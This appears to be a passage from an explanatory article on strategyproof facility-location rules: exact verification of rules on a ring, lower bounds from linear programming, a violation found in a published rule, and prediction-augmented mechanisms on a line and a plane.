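To verify a rule, the program subtracts a person's expected distance after telling the truth from their expected distance after lying. Each expected distance is a sum of probabilities multiplied by distances. Within a small enough region, each probability and each distance is linear in the locations, so the difference is quadratic. The program splits the space into finitely many such regions and uses exact fractions to check that the quadratic is nonnegative in each. If a check fails, the program returns a set of locations where someone can gain by lying. It checks the bound on total distance in the same way.

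A second program verifies limits that apply to every strategyproof rule. It considers only reports and facilities at 240 points around the ring. Any strategyproof rule for the whole ring can be converted into one for these points without worsening its ratio, so a limit for the points also holds for the ring. Finding the best rule for the points is a linear program. A solution to its dual problem gives a lower bound on the best possible ratio, which the verifier checks with exact arithmetic. The resulting bound shows that no strategyproof rule for the ring can guarantee a ratio below 1.0591.

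The best possible factor for three people on a ring therefore lies between 1.0591 and 1.10747. These are worst-case ratios that require no prior. The search also found rules that improve on random dictatorship in 12 other settings. For example, when three equally long roads join the same two points, the new rule lowers the factor for three people from 4/3 to 1.2028.

Claude Opus 5.5 ran the search, choosing what to try next and writing the procedures over more than 100 experiments. The results depend on the mathematical argument and on the verifiers, which language models also wrote under the researchers' direction. They don't depend on Claude's reasoning being correct, because a rule counts only if the verifier accepts it.

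Rogowski and Dziubiński also ran their own search using rounded arithmetic, which produced a rule with an estimated factor of 1.072288. They do not count this as certified, because rounding could hide a small violation. They converted four coarser versions into exact fractions, and all four passed the exact verifier, but none improved on 1.10747.

Their check of an earlier rule shows why small violations matter. Meir had published a second rule, with a claimed factor of 7/6, that squares the lengths of the opposite stretches of road and sets a minimum on each square. With residents at 0, 3 and 4 on the 8 km ring, the resident at 0 expects to travel 2.897 km after a truthful report and 2.879 km after reporting 1. The saving is only 18 metres, but it means the rule is not strategyproof. In the same example, the total distance is 1.181 times the optimum, which exceeds the claimed 7/6. A sampled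 test with a tolerance of 0.0025 of the ring's length, or 20 metres, would not have counted this lie as a violation even if the sample had included it.

Certification takes a lot of computing time, however. Rogowski and Dziubiński allowed up to 12 hours for each attempt to verify a rule, and all but one of the rules they certified were for three people. They leave extending the method to several facilities for future work. The certified rule for the ring is also much harder to read than evolved Python code.

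### Rules that take a prediction as advice

Machine learning can also give a hand-designed rule a forecast of the best site, perhaps based on past data about where people live. The rule must remain strategyproof however good or bad the forecast is.

Researchers score such a rule by its consistency, which is its worst-case ratio to the optimum when the prediction is right, and its robustness, which is its worst-case ratio when the prediction may be arbitrarily wrong. Always building at the predicted site has a perfect consistency of 1, but its robustness is unbounded, as it is for any rule that ignores the reports.

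On a line, the median already minimises average distance, so a prediction cannot help. A prediction can help minimise the longest distance anyone travels, for which no deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee less than twice the optimum without one. In 2025, Chan and colleagues analysed the rule that puts every phantom ballot at the predicted site. Its consistency is 1 and its robustness is 2, so a bad prediction never makes the guarantee worse than it would be without one.

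Suppose Rosa, Sam and Tara live at 1, 2 and 9 km. The best site is at 5 km, where the longest distance to a home is 4 km. If the prediction is 5, the rule builds there. If it is 6, Rosa travels 5 km, or 1.25 times the optimum. If it is 50, the rule builds at the nearest home, Tara's, and Rosa travels 8 km, or twice the optimum. In general, if the prediction misses the best site by η times the optimal longest distance, the resulting longest distance is at most 1 + min(1, η) times the optimum.

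Chan and colleagues prove that no deterministic strategyproof rule has a better guarantee for any size of error. Among deterministic strategyproof rules that treat everyone alike and build wherever everyone agrees, this rule is also the only one with a consistency below 2 and bounded robustness. *Mechanism Design with Outliers and Predictions* (2025) proves that if the planner may leave a set number of outlying residents out of the calculation, no deterministic strategyproof rule has both.

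Predictions can reduce the average distance when people live on a plane, where no strategyproof rule is always optimal. Taking the median of the east–west and north–south coordinates separately guarantees an average distance of at most √2 (about 1.414) times the optimum, and no deterministic strategyproof rule does better. A rule from 2022 adds copies of the predicted site to the reports before taking these medians. With one copy for every two people, its consistency is 1.054 and its robustness is 3.162. With one copy for every ten people, the figures are 1.292 and 1.579.

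Barak (2026), in *Facility Location Mechanism Design*, improves this rule by rotating the map through a random angle before taking the medians. The angle does not depend on the reports, so nobody can gain by lying, whatever the angle. Without a prediction, the rotation improves the guarantee from 1.414 to 4/π (about 1.273) in expectation. With one copy of the prediction for every ten people, consistency improves to 1.273 and robustness to 1.556.
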